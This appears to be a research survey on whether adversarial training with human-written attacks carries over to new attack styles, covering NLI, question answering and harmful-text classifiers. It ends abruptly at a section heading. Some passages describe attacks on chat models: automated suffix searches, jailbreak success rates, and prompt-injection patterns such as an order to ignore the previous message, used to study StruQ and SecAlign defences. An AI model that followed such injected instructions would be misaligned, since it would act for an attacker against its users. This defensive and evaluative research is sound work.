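# Whether robustness from human-written adversarial training data transfers to unseen attack styles

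## Training on human-written attacks and what counts as transfer

In adversarial data collection, people write inputs for training and testing a language model. They see the model's answers as they write, and earn a reward when the model gets a valid input wrong. Researchers then train the model, or its successor, on these inputs. This is one kind of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that a model handles badly and add them to its training data. Programs usually find these inputs for image classifiers, while paid writers often produce them for language models.

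Researchers began training models on human-written attacks because they suspected that models were using shortcuts to get high test scores. In language inference, a model must decide whether a passage supports a statement. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a model on the statements without the passages. It still answered about 72% of the questions in a popular test set correctly, while guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right. A model that relies on such shortcuts should be easy to fool, and training it on examples that fool it might remove the shortcuts. This training usually makes a model harder to fool in the same way, but it is much less clear whether it helps against other kinds of attack or on ordinary text from a new source.

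### The collection loop

Nie and colleagues ran a typical loop. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, received a passage and a target answer such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement for which that answer was correct. The interface then showed the probability the model gave each possible answer. If the model chose correctly, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people checked every example that had fooled the model, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers threw out any example that still had no agreement. Writers earned a bonus for each fooling example that survived the check. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data and older data, and the next group of writers tried to fool that model.

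Most examples written in such a loop never fool the model. Over three rounds, Nie and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten examples both fooled the model and passed the check. They kept the failed attempts for training and built the test sets only from the verified successes. "Adversarial data" therefore describes how people wrote the examples, and a given training example may be quite easy.

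The reward shapes what people write. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid $0.75 for a set of five questions and $0.15 more for each question the model got wrong, so a writer who fooled it five times doubled the fee. Such a bonus needs the label check, because the quickest way to make a model "wrong" is to attach a wrong answer to an easy input. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore paid the bonus only after other workers had relabelled the example without seeing the writer's label. The reward does not have to be money. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) awarded game points with no cash value.

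A model in the loop is static if it never changes and dynamic if the researchers retrain it between rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran both versions for 20 rounds, along with a control condition (standard data collection) in which people did the same writing task with no model to fool. Writers fooled the static model at a fairly constant rate, but their success rate against the dynamic model fell over the rounds. A writer who finds one good trick can keep using it on a static model, while retraining tends to stop the trick from working and pushes the writer to look for another. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, which describes a public platform for running such loops, warn that retraining can also lead to circular progress, where writers target the newest model's weakness and the retrained model forgets what it had learned in earlier rounds.

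People alter text far more slowly than programs do, but they can judge what the right answer is after the alteration. Dinan and colleagues point out that a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas a small change to an image rarely changes what the image shows. A weak model will not detect the reversal. Automated attacks on language models therefore either use tasks where software can compute the right answer or make changes so small that the answer presumably stays the same. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used human attackers because its task, spotting physical injury in fiction, had no automated source of correct labels. People invent the attack and also judge whether it counts. The judging is harder when the model writes free text, since many different replies may be acceptable, and Dynabench at first kept to tasks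 with a fixed set of labels or an answer taken from a passage.

### Three tasks and how researchers score them

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. In span question answering, the model reads a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the marked text is identical to the reference answer. F1 is more lenient because it gives credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer). If the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%, but exact match marks the answer wrong. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) counted the model as fooled only when F1 was 40% or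 less, so "New York City" would not have counted as fooling it. Kaushik and colleagues used the same threshold.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example from Nie and colleagues' data, the text explains that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer added the statement that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, which contradicts the text, but the model labeled it as entailed. Some projects merge "contradicts" and "neither" into one label, "not entailed", because people often disagree about which of the two applies. The usual metric is accuracy.

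The third task is detecting harmful text, and projects define harm differently. Dinan and colleagues asked for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger met online, the hate-speech task on Dynabench covers hate against protected characteristics, and Ziegler and colleagues looked for story continuations in which a character is injured. Many of these projects also report F1, but here precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is one minus recall, or the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as harmless. A classifier that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the share of harmless text blocked is also reported. On ordinary test data, each of Ziegler and colleagues' classifiers missed only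 two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets but blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones.

For chat models, researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound. The rate depends on which harmful requests the attackers start from, what the attackers know and may do, which judge (a person or a program) decides whether a reply counts as a success, and how the researchers combine repeated tries. The last factor alone can outweigh the others. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try will work at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, so the same model could be reported with a rate of 1% or 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison sound when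 both rates estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures success validly. To show that training lowered a success rate, researchers need to use at least the same judge and the same number of tries before and after training.

### How far a test lies from the training data

The tests that researchers have applied to adversarially trained models form a rough order, according to how much of the original collection changes.

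The test closest to the training data uses held-out examples from the same writers, so only the individual inputs are new. A slightly harder test uses new writers who are given the same instructions. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' examples for testing. After training on all three rounds, their RoBERTa model (a pretrained language model widely used at the time) scored 49.7% on those examples and 53.7% on the whole test set. They call the difference negligible, but four percentage points seems a little large for that.

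The next case is human-written attacks on a different model, which has different weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues collected separate question sets against three models of increasing strength, so researchers can train on questions aimed at one model and test on questions aimed at another.

Challenge sets test models on chosen phenomena, and their examples are not collected by fooling the model under test. Stress tests for natural language inference cover antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation, word overlap and misspellings. HateCheck is a suite of diagnostic cases for hate speech detection.

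Out-of-domain data are ordinary examples from a different source than the training data. For example, a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles might be tested on questions about biomedical papers or school textbooks.

In tool-assisted attacks, a person again writes the attack, but with help from software. Ziegler and colleagues' interface highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When the writer clicked on a word, the interface listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower that score.

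Automated attacks don't require a person to write each input. Kiela and colleagues list several that worked on models of the time, including changing a single character and adding a sentence to a passage. Against chat models, a program may search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

The middle of the order is debatable. Out-of-domain data contain no attacks, so they test whether the model can do its job elsewhere, and a textbook question is not obviously "farther" from the training data than a list of sentences containing negations. The two ends are clearer, because a held-out example shares its author, topic and purpose with the training data, while a machine-made string may share none of them.

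### Measuring the gain

Suppose a classifier scores 60 on some unseen test. After training on 10,000 additional adversarial examples it scores 72, and the developer reports a gain of 12 points. Now suppose a second copy of the classifier trains on 10,000 additional examples that people wrote with no model to fool, and scores 70. Ten of the twelve points came from having more data. Had the second copy reached 75, the adversarial examples would have been the worse purchase, and the before-and-after figure would still read +12. (These numbers are invented.)

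The transfer gain compares the two copies with each other and leaves the starting score out. For a test e,

T(e) = S(adversarially trained, e) − S(standard-trained, e),

where S is the score and both models have had equally much data based on the same source texts. For false negative rates and attack success rates, where low is good, the sign has to be reversed. The same subtraction works on held-out examples from the original writers, but there it measures robustness to the collected attacks and no transfer has taken place.

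Real experiments show how large the error can be. When a test set contains only examples that fooled a certain model, that model scores zero on it, so almost any change to the model looks like progress. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT, another pretrained language model, on the same data with a different random starting point and order of examples. Its exact match on the questions that had fooled the original rose from 0 to 19.7. In the offensive-language experiments of Dinan and colleagues, the baseline also began at zero, and three rounds of adversarial training brought F1 on the adversarial test to 67.6. The same number of examples collected the standard way brought it to 41.8. The difference attributable to the adversarial setting is therefore 25.8 points, which is still large but well under half of the apparent improvement, and it was measured on the kind of test closest to the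 training data.

A matched control is hard to obtain. Bartolo and colleagues drew 10,000 questions from the existing SQuAD dataset, using the same passages as their adversarial questions. This matched size and topic, but different workers had written the SQuAD questions at a different time. Nie and colleagues matched size by replacing part of two older inference datasets with their own data. The passages in one of the older datasets are short image captions, while theirs run to several sentences, so any gain may come partly from longer texts. Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. Nearly half of the adversarial snippets that people wrote without tools contained an injury, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones, so the swap changed the mix of labels as well as the difficulty. Among the projects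 here, only Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to fool a model or to write without one, using a shared pool of passages.

A set of adversarial examples can also cost more than a standard set of the same size. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a verified adversarial inference example near $1.00, against $0.64 for an example in one of the older standard sets. For the same money, a developer could buy about one and a half times as many standard examples, which might erase a transfer gain of a point or two.

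### Two readings of a gain

Suppose that T(e) is clearly positive on attacks similar to the collected ones. One explanation is that the model has become better at the task, because the writers found skills it lacked, such as handling negation, arithmetic or figurative language, and their examples taught it those skills. The other is that the model has become resistant to the attacks in the collection, because it has learned the patterns these writers tend to use against the model they were attacking.

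Wallace and colleagues hope that many rounds against an improving model would eventually cover most of what a task requires, but they also warn that writers could settle on a narrow set of odd examples. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) states a similar expectation about the data of Nie and colleagues, that writers explore widely at first and then converge on the kinds of reasoning that are hardest for the particular model they are attacking. If so, that model affects which examples enter the data, and some of what a new model learns from them will be specific to the old model's weaknesses.

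The readings make different predictions about distant tests. If training improved the model's competence, it should do better on challenge sets and on ordinary questions from new sources. If training instead taught resistance to the collected attacks, the gains should be largest on held-out examples, smaller on human attacks against another model, and perhaps absent on ordinary text, where performance could even fall if the model has learned to treat every question as a trick. Automated attacks distinguish the readings less clearly. A model could handle negation perfectly and still fail on a string of characters that no person would think of writing, so failure on these attacks is weak evidence against competence.

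## What writers put into the data and what a model can learn from it

An example gets into a set of fooling examples only if a writer thinks of it and the model in the loop gets it wrong. Both conditions limit what another model can learn from the data.

### How fooling a model selects examples

Let w(x) be the probability that a writer submits the valid example x, and let M be the model in the loop. Among the fooling examples, the probability of x is

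p(x) = w(x) · 1[M is wrong on x] / Z.

The term 1[…] equals 1 when M gets x wrong and 0 when M gets it right. Z is the share of all submissions that fool M, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the definition of a conditional probability. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, model data collection in almost the same way, except that their writers find all of a model's errors, each as often as it occurs in the data of interest, which makes w unnecessary. The paper calls this setup idealized, and real writers are surely more selective.

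Suppose that everything people write for some task involves one of three phenomena, A, B and C, and that nobody thinks of a fourth, D. (The numbers are invented.)

| Phenomenon | Share of what people write | Model's error rate | Share of submissions that involve it and fool the model | Share of fooling examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 5.0% | 43% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 26% |
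| D | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Of the submissions, 11.5% fool the model, and dividing each entry in the fourth column by 11.5% gives the last column. C now has about five times its original share, as the project intended. The model rarely fails on A, but people write so much of it that it still supplies nearly a third of the examples. D stays at zero because no writer submits it, even though the model fails on it every time. D might be a dialect that none of the writers speaks, or a string of characters that only a program would produce.

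If the researchers retrain the model and its error rate on C drops from 60% to 10%, only 9% of submissions in the next round will fool the model. B will make up 56% of those fooling examples, and C's share will fall to 6%. Retraining shifts the collection from C towards B, but it can't shift it towards D.

In practice w changes too, because writers see the model's answers and want a bonus. A writer who notices that C works will write more of it, and adversarial writers in question answering came to favour some types of question over others. This drift matters most in projects like that of Nie and colleagues, who kept the failed attempts for training. If a project keeps every attempt, the training data follow w, and the model influences the data only through what writers learn to try. The full selection effect then appears only in the test sets.

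Selection also magnifies labeling mistakes. Suppose 1% of submissions carry a wrong label that the checkers miss. When the model answers one of these items correctly, its answer doesn't match the label, so the project counts the item as fooling the model. With the model in the table, which is right on 88.5% of submissions, mislabeled items would make up about 7% of the fooling examples. With a better model that errs on only 2% of valid submissions, they would make up about a third. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for repeated rounds. If the randomly labeled part of the data is larger than the error rate that training can reach, such items come to make up a sizeable fraction of the collected data.

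Their result for clean labels is more encouraging. If training in each round reaches an error rate of ε on that round's data, a majority vote among the models from the first three rounds has an error rate on the order of ε², so 10% might fall to about 1%. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error, since a later model may forget examples that earlier ones had right. When Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on an image dataset and a language inference dataset, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. Both the theoretical result and the simulations assume that writers can find every error.

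### Test sets built by fooling a model

On a test set that consists of M's failures, M scores zero. The error rate of another model N depends on how often the two fail together:

error of N on the test set = P(M and N are both wrong) / P(M is wrong).

If a model N has exactly the error rates in the table, but its mistakes on each phenomenon are unrelated to M's, both models get 88.5% of ordinary submissions right. On the fooling examples, N errs on 5% of the A items, 20% of the B items and 60% of the C items, or 26% overall, so it scores 74%. M scores 0%, and a close relative of M that is equally good on ordinary submissions but repeats half of M's mistakes scores 50%. The test is harder than ordinary data for all three models, and much harder for M and its relatives.

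In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect with 18 pretrained models on two inference tasks and two multiple-choice tasks. Human-written datasets are expensive, so few exist that target different models, and most of the experiments instead used a program to filter existing test sets. The program took one of the 18 models as the adversary and trained 64 small classifiers on random parts of the training data, using the adversary's internal representation of each example. It then dropped every test item that at least three quarters of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the remaining items. In the formula, w comes from the existing test set, and the filter does the selecting.

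Filtering with a stronger adversary produced a harder test set for every task. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full validation set of MultiNLI, a standard inference test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of the DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary was used. Some of that is probably noise, because the scores were so close after filtering that a few items could change the order. But a model usually fell several places when it was used as the adversary itself, and it never rose.

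Phang and colleagues also measured how much the original annotators had agreed on the labels of the items left after filtering. On both inference tasks, agreement fell from roughly 88% on the full set to 73% after the strongest filter. Items with low agreement may be mislabeled, ambiguous or just difficult, and these cases can't be told apart from an accuracy score alone.

A small part of the study used human-written attacks. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, writers had attacked RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa-large on older inference data only, it scored markedly below chance on these rounds, while most other models scored close to chance. Results were broadly similar on the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets for writers, so Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion. Still,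 one would expect a model closely related to the target to score below chance, whereas a model that merely found the items difficult would score near chance.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building tests from a model's failures. They argue that a test should cover every skill a task requires, and that this method leaves out whatever the model already does well, even if the task depends on it. The method also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can rank higher with a model that makes different mistakes from the adversary's but not fewer, just as N beats M above by 74 points with no advantage on ordinary submissions. They would rather see large, carefully labeled ordinary tests. They also see a use for occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to collect valid examples that fool each of several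 systems, because every system then faces attacks aimed at it.

The objection affects how far one can trust a gain on a test set written to fool M, but it doesn't settle whether adversarial examples make good training data. A model trained on standard data is at a disadvantage on such a test set if it resembles M, and it often does, because M itself usually learned from standard data. Part of the measured advantage of adversarial training may therefore come from making the model less like M. This problem doesn't arise on a challenge set or on ordinary text.

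More recent results on larger models are mixed. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Orlova and colleagues, 2025) reworded items in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without changing their meaning. Some rewordings hurt one model more than others and changed the rankings. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, addresses the opposite concern, that models which helped filter the test items might have an advantage on them. Only two of the five model families involved in the filtering scored conspicuously well, and the paper attributes this to their generally strong safety training.

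### Four explanations of a gain

Competence at the task and resistance to the collected attacks can each arise in two ways, which lead to different results on distant tests.

Full competence is a skill that the model can use anywhere. The model may instead gain only coverage, which means it learns to handle the phenomena in the data in roughly the forms the writers used, but does no better on other forms. In the example above, training might fix C as these writers express it and nothing else.

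A model can resist attacks by learning to recognize them. Adversarial writers may share habits, such as contorted phrasing or a twist in the last clause, and the model can learn that texts with these signs usually have a particular label. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their injury classifier had learned something similar.

A classifier may also catch more attacks after training only because it has become stricter. Most classifiers compute a score and reject everything above a threshold. Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless text before training, then catches 95% of attacks and blocks 25% of harmless text afterwards. The developer might have got the same result by lowering the old classifier's threshold. A developer can rule this out by setting both classifiers to block the same share of harmless text and comparing how many attacks each catches.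 The same problem can occur without an explicit threshold. A natural language inference model that has learned to answer "not entailed" more often will look robust on a test where that is usually the right answer.

For a classifier of harmful text, the explanations lead to these expectations:

| Explanation | Collected phenomena in new forms | Attacks no writer thought of | Ordinary harmless text | Harmless text that looks like an attack |
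|---|---|---|---|---|
| New competence | Catches more | Catches more where the skill applies | No worse | No worse |
| Coverage of particular phenomena | Little change | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Recognition of attack signs | Catches more only if the signs are present | No change unless the signs are present | Little change | Blocks much more |
| Stricter threshold | Catches more | Catches more | Blocks more | Blocks more |

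A test made up only of attacks can't distinguish a model that has a stricter threshold from one whose robustness transfers well. Adding ordinary harmless text reveals the stricter threshold, but checking whether the model just recognizes what attacks look like requires harmless text that resembles an attack. More than one of these explanations can be true. A model might learn some arithmetic from adversarial data and also become more likely to flag any question that contains a number.

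### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Two experiments from 2019 show how to separate some of these explanations. Both used data from templates or simple programs, so the researchers could control exactly what the data contained. The models they tested are now long out of date.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied why models fail on challenge sets. They took models already trained on a task's standard data and trained them further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, stopping when the score on the original development data no longer improved. Then they tested each model on new items from the challenge set and on the original test set.

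If the challenge score rises roughly to the original score, and the original score does not fall, the conclusion is that the standard training data had a gap. If neither score moves, the weakness is probably in the model. A fall in the original score suggests that the two datasets conflict, for instance because a phrase goes with one label in the challenge set and another in the original data.

They found all three patterns. Two of the inference stress tests add a meaningless phrase, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to the statement the model has to judge. ESIM, an inference model from before BERT, needed only 100 examples (less than 0.03% of its original training data) to close more than 90% of the gap to its original score on both. It did not get worse on the original test. Neither ESIM nor a second inference model improved much on misspellings, and a version of ESIM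 that read words letter by letter did no better. The two models also improved little on passages lengthened with a phrase repeated five times, although ESIM had started only 2.5 points below its original score there.

On the numerical reasoning set, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the second model did so with 750, but both lost substantial performance on the original test. It is hard to believe that 100 examples can teach a model arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three crude rules label 82% of this challenge set correctly. The rules answer "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", "neutral" if the second sentence contains one of these phrases, and "entailment" otherwise. The models could therefore score well by picking up on two phrases, without comparing any numbers.

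Question answering gave a similar result. The challenge set Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence, worded to resemble the question, to the end of each passage. After training on 400 of these examples, the question-answering model BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap between its original and challenge test scores, but had lost about 7% on the original test. The added sentence always came last, so the model could learn to ignore the last sentence, which can hurt its accuracy on ordinary passages.

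Of the four explanations, coverage seems to fit the quick recoveries best, but the coverage is very narrow. A model that has learned to ignore "and false is not true" has learned something about that phrase and probably nothing about negation. The numerical and question-answering results look more like recognition of signs in the data, with worse performance on ordinary text. But the method can't show which explanation is right, because the fine-tuning and test examples come from the same challenge set. A model that has learned the phenomenon and a model that has learned the quirks of the set would both pass.

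### Whether training carries over to other forms

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) changed one property of the data at a time between training and testing. They studied the dative alternation ("I baked him a cake" versus "I baked a cake for him") and reasoning about "more than" and "less than" in language inference, using a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

They turned suitable sentences from MultiNLI into templates by replacing parts of each with empty slots, which crowdworkers filled with new phrases. Combining the phrases gave hundreds of sentences per template. A program then wrote the statements to be judged and worked out the correct labels. This produced about 91,000 examples from 28 templates for the dative and about 602,000 from 30 templates for numbers. Because they controlled the slots, they could change the verb or the numbers while keeping the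 sentence structure fixed, or the reverse.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 51% on the dative examples, which had only two possible labels, and 40% on the numerical ones, against 85% on MultiNLI. It answered "entailment" on nearly every dative example because the two sentences shared almost all their words. After fine-tuning on 4,000 dative examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right and lost about 2 points on MultiNLI. It needed about 10,000 numerical examples to do well on those and came close to a perfect score at 100,000, with losses on MultiNLI of up to 6.5 points. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, the model could learn both phenomena, but the original training data did not cover them adequately.

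Rozen and colleagues then varied the verbs and the complexity of the sentences. A model that had learned the dative with some verbs did about as well on verbs absent from its training examples, so it had learned more than a list of verbs. Training on short, simple sentences was enough for a model to handle simple test sentences, but on complex ones it did worse than a model trained on complex sentences.

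The results for numbers showed the opposite pattern. Moving from simple to complex sentences lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points after 3,000 training examples. But when the model was trained on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. It did far better on numbers within the training range. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorized which of two particular numbers is larger. Their diagnosis, a weakness in the model, contradicts the one the plain inoculation test would have given.

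Asking whether a model learned the phenomenon is therefore too coarse. The same model, trained in much the same way, generalized the dative to new verbs but failed to generalize "more than" to new numbers. A test within the training range would not have revealed the second failure, however many held-out examples it contained.

Human attackers write more varied text than a template produces, so training on it may transfer better to unseen attacks, but nobody controls which properties the writers vary. If most of them used small whole numbers in their arithmetic questions, a model trained on those questions could do poorly on other numbers, and a test set written by the same people wouldn't detect the problem.

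### Similar tests on newer models

Researchers have continued to use inoculation on later models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa-large on inference from tables, with 100 to 300 altered examples. Performance improved on the difficult altered items and got worse on the original tests. (*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* also has a near namesake. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different technique, which elicits an unwanted trait during training in order to suppress it later.)

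Large models today start with far more general skill than BERT had, so they can lose more of it in fine-tuning. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash were fine-tuned on ordinary inference data and improved on tests of the same kind. On difficult tests from other sources, they scored about 5% and 11% lower than the same models had before fine-tuning, when given a few examples in the prompt. They still did much better on those tests than smaller BERT-type models. The training data were not adversarial, so the result is not direct evidence about examples written to fool a model. It does show that even for a capable model, improvement on tests similar to the training data is poor evidence of improvement on other tests.

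The clearest recent evidence separating recognition of attacks from general strictness comes from defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has to process. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. The attacks in such training data mostly follow a few handmade patterns, such as an order to ignore the previous message, so they are less varied than those a crowd of paid writers would produce.

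Li and colleagues used only harmless prompts. Llama 3 refused 2.15% of ordinary safe prompts before training with the StruQ defence and 0.73% afterwards, so it had not become stricter in general. On 113 safe prompts that contained words typical of attacks, its refusals rose from 7% to 12%. This suggests that it had learned to recognise such words, although the increase amounts to only six refusals. After the same training, Mistral's refusals of ordinary safe prompts rose from 0.89% to 11%, which looks more like a stricter threshold for refusing.

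A much larger effect appeared when one prompt contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions. Injected instructions usually come after the legitimate text, and the defended models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes second as an injection. On MMLU questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. BiDAF could have learned a similar shortcut from Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always came at the end.

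Li and colleagues also tested separate filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. For these, they could compare the same safe prompts with and without the suspicious words. ProtectAI's filter rejected 54% of the prompts with the words and 24% without them. A filter from the company deepset rejected 88% with the words and 87% without them, and it also rejected 66% of ordinary safe prompts. ProtectAI's filter was reacting largely to vocabulary, while deepset's rejected most of the prompts it was given. Both could have scored well on a test made up only of attacks. Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks, though they say it is unclear how many real attacks a model would then let through.

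## One round of collection in question answering

Some of the most careful evidence on replacing ordinary training examples with adversarial ones comes from span question answering. In 2020, Bartolo and colleagues reported that models trained on questions written to fool a model also handled ordinary questions well. A year later, Kaushik and colleagues concluded from a randomized study that such training usually helps on other adversarial questions and hurts on ordinary ones. Their results differ less than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining difference comes from what each group compared the adversarial data with.

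### A randomized comparison

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned their question writers, 741 of the study's 984 crowdworkers, to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a slightly stronger pretrained model), and the third wrote with no model to fool. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each taken from the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Each group wrote five questions per passage, or about 50,000 questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

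Both models in the loop were static and had been trained on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs questions people typed into a search engine with passages from Wikipedia. On new examples of that kind, BERT reached an exact match score of 73.1 and ELECTRA 74.2.

To build the training sets, the researchers counted how many of the five adversarial questions for each passage had fooled the model. If three had fooled BERT, for example, they put those three in a fooling set, three picked at random from the same five in a mixed set, and three picked at random from the standard writers' questions in a standard set. They left out passages on which BERT had answered all five correctly. The three sets therefore cover the same passages, with the same number of questions for each. Each set has about 11,300 training questions, while those built around ELECTRA's failures have about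 14,600 each.

The mixed set only partly separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Passages with many fooling questions supply more of the set, so questions that fooled the model are overrepresented. The BERT sets, including the questions kept for testing, hold about 13,600 questions from at most 5,460 passages, or an average of at least 2.5 fooling questions per passage. At least half of the mixed set had probably fooled BERT too.

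One passage reports that the Blondie song "One Way or Another" reached number 24 on the Billboard Hot 100 and number 7 on a Canadian chart. A writer fooled BERT by asking which chart the song had climbed besides Billboard's. To answer, the reader must set aside the chart named in the question and find the other one. A standard writer with a passage about *The Dark Side of the Moon* asked which company released the album, which can be answered from a single phrase.

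### Gains on adversarial questions and losses elsewhere

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times per setting, and averaged the scores. They tested the models on the three adversarial sets that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and on 12 datasets from a 2019 competition in generalization. Those 12 datasets include news stories, biomedical papers, school textbooks, exam questions and trivia.

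RoBERTa gives the cleanest comparison. It was not in the loop, and its scores varied little between runs. On the questions collected against RoBERTa, the model trained on the fooling set had an exact match of 21.9 and the one trained on the standard set 12.8, so

T = 21.9 − 12.8 = +9.1 points.

It also gained 9.7 points on DROP (34.1 against 24.4), a dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. But it lost 10.2 points on NewsQA's questions about news articles (33.8 against 44.0) and 6.4 on SQuAD (60.0 against 66.4). The table shows RoBERTa's transfer gains in exact-match points. For the last two columns, the researchers added the new questions to the 23,100 original ones, and the comparison model trained on the original data plus the standard set.

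| Test | Fooling set alone | Mixed set alone | Original data + fooling set | Original data + mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against RoBERTa | +9.1 | +8.5 | +9.1 | +8.5 |
| Questions written against BERT | +10.2 | +11.3 | +9.3 | +9.1 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | +6.3 | +8.0 | +6.2 | +7.2 |
| DROP | +9.7 | +13.7 | +3.1 | +6.3 |
| NewsQA | −10.2 | −4.5 | −10.3 | −2.6 |
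| TriviaQA | −10.0 | −3.7 | −9.2 | −1.3 |
| SQuAD | −6.4 | −1.0 | −8.4 | −1.3 |
| Natural Questions | −6.3 | +0.2 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | −5.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| RACE (exam questions) | −1.3 | +2.1 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Mean of all 11 datasets except DROP | −7.3 | −2.6 | −6.3 | −1.3 |

Trained on the fooling set alone, RoBERTa did better on all four adversarial tests and worse on all eleven others. Exact match could exaggerate the losses if adversarial writers marked longer or shorter answers than other people do. But F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, also fell, by 11.2 points on NewsQA and 4.6 on SQuAD.

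RoBERTa's gains can't come entirely from having become less like the model under attack, a possibility that the results of Phang and colleagues raise. RoBERTa improved slightly more on questions written against BERT than on those written against RoBERTa, and it also improved on those written against BiDAF, an older and very different model. Something about how people write adversarial questions seems to carry over from one target to another.

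The questions written against ELECTRA produced the same pattern, with smaller changes. RoBERTa trained on the questions that had fooled ELECTRA gained 4.3 points on the set collected against RoBERTa and lost 6.1 on NewsQA. It lost an average of 2.7 points over the eleven datasets.

BERT itself did much worse. After training on the questions that had fooled it, it lost to the standard-trained BERT on all 12 datasets, by 9.8 points on average and by 3.1 points even on DROP. On the adversarial sets, it gained 1.9 points on questions written against RoBERTa and 0.6 on those written against BERT, but lost 5.0 on those written against BiDAF. These averages are hard to trust because the ten runs varied so much. On the standard writers' held-out questions, the standard deviation was 10.0 points for BERT trained on the fooling set and 0.5 for BERT trained on the standard set. A single run a little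 over 30 points below the other nine could produce that spread, but it would lower the average by only about 3 points, so one failed run can't account for the whole loss.

Some of the published figures should be read with caution. For the fooling set, Kaushik and colleagues write that RoBERTa gained 9.3 points on questions written against BERT and 6.2 on those written against BiDAF, but their tables show these differences after the original data was added. They also give BERT's F1 on BioASQ as 30.3, with the same value and standard deviation as the exact match score one row below. The resulting 25-point loss in F1 is probably due to a copying error; the loss in exact match is 11.6 points. Several ELECTRA rows repeat values from other rows, so the conclusions about that model are weaker.

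The ten runs repeat the training but not the collection, so the standard deviations don't account for the chance that one group happened to include better writers. With more than 700 writers, this is probably a minor worry, though a few very productive people could still have shaped a group's questions. After assigning writers to groups, the researchers also discarded the work of anyone with too many invalid questions, which may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

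### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

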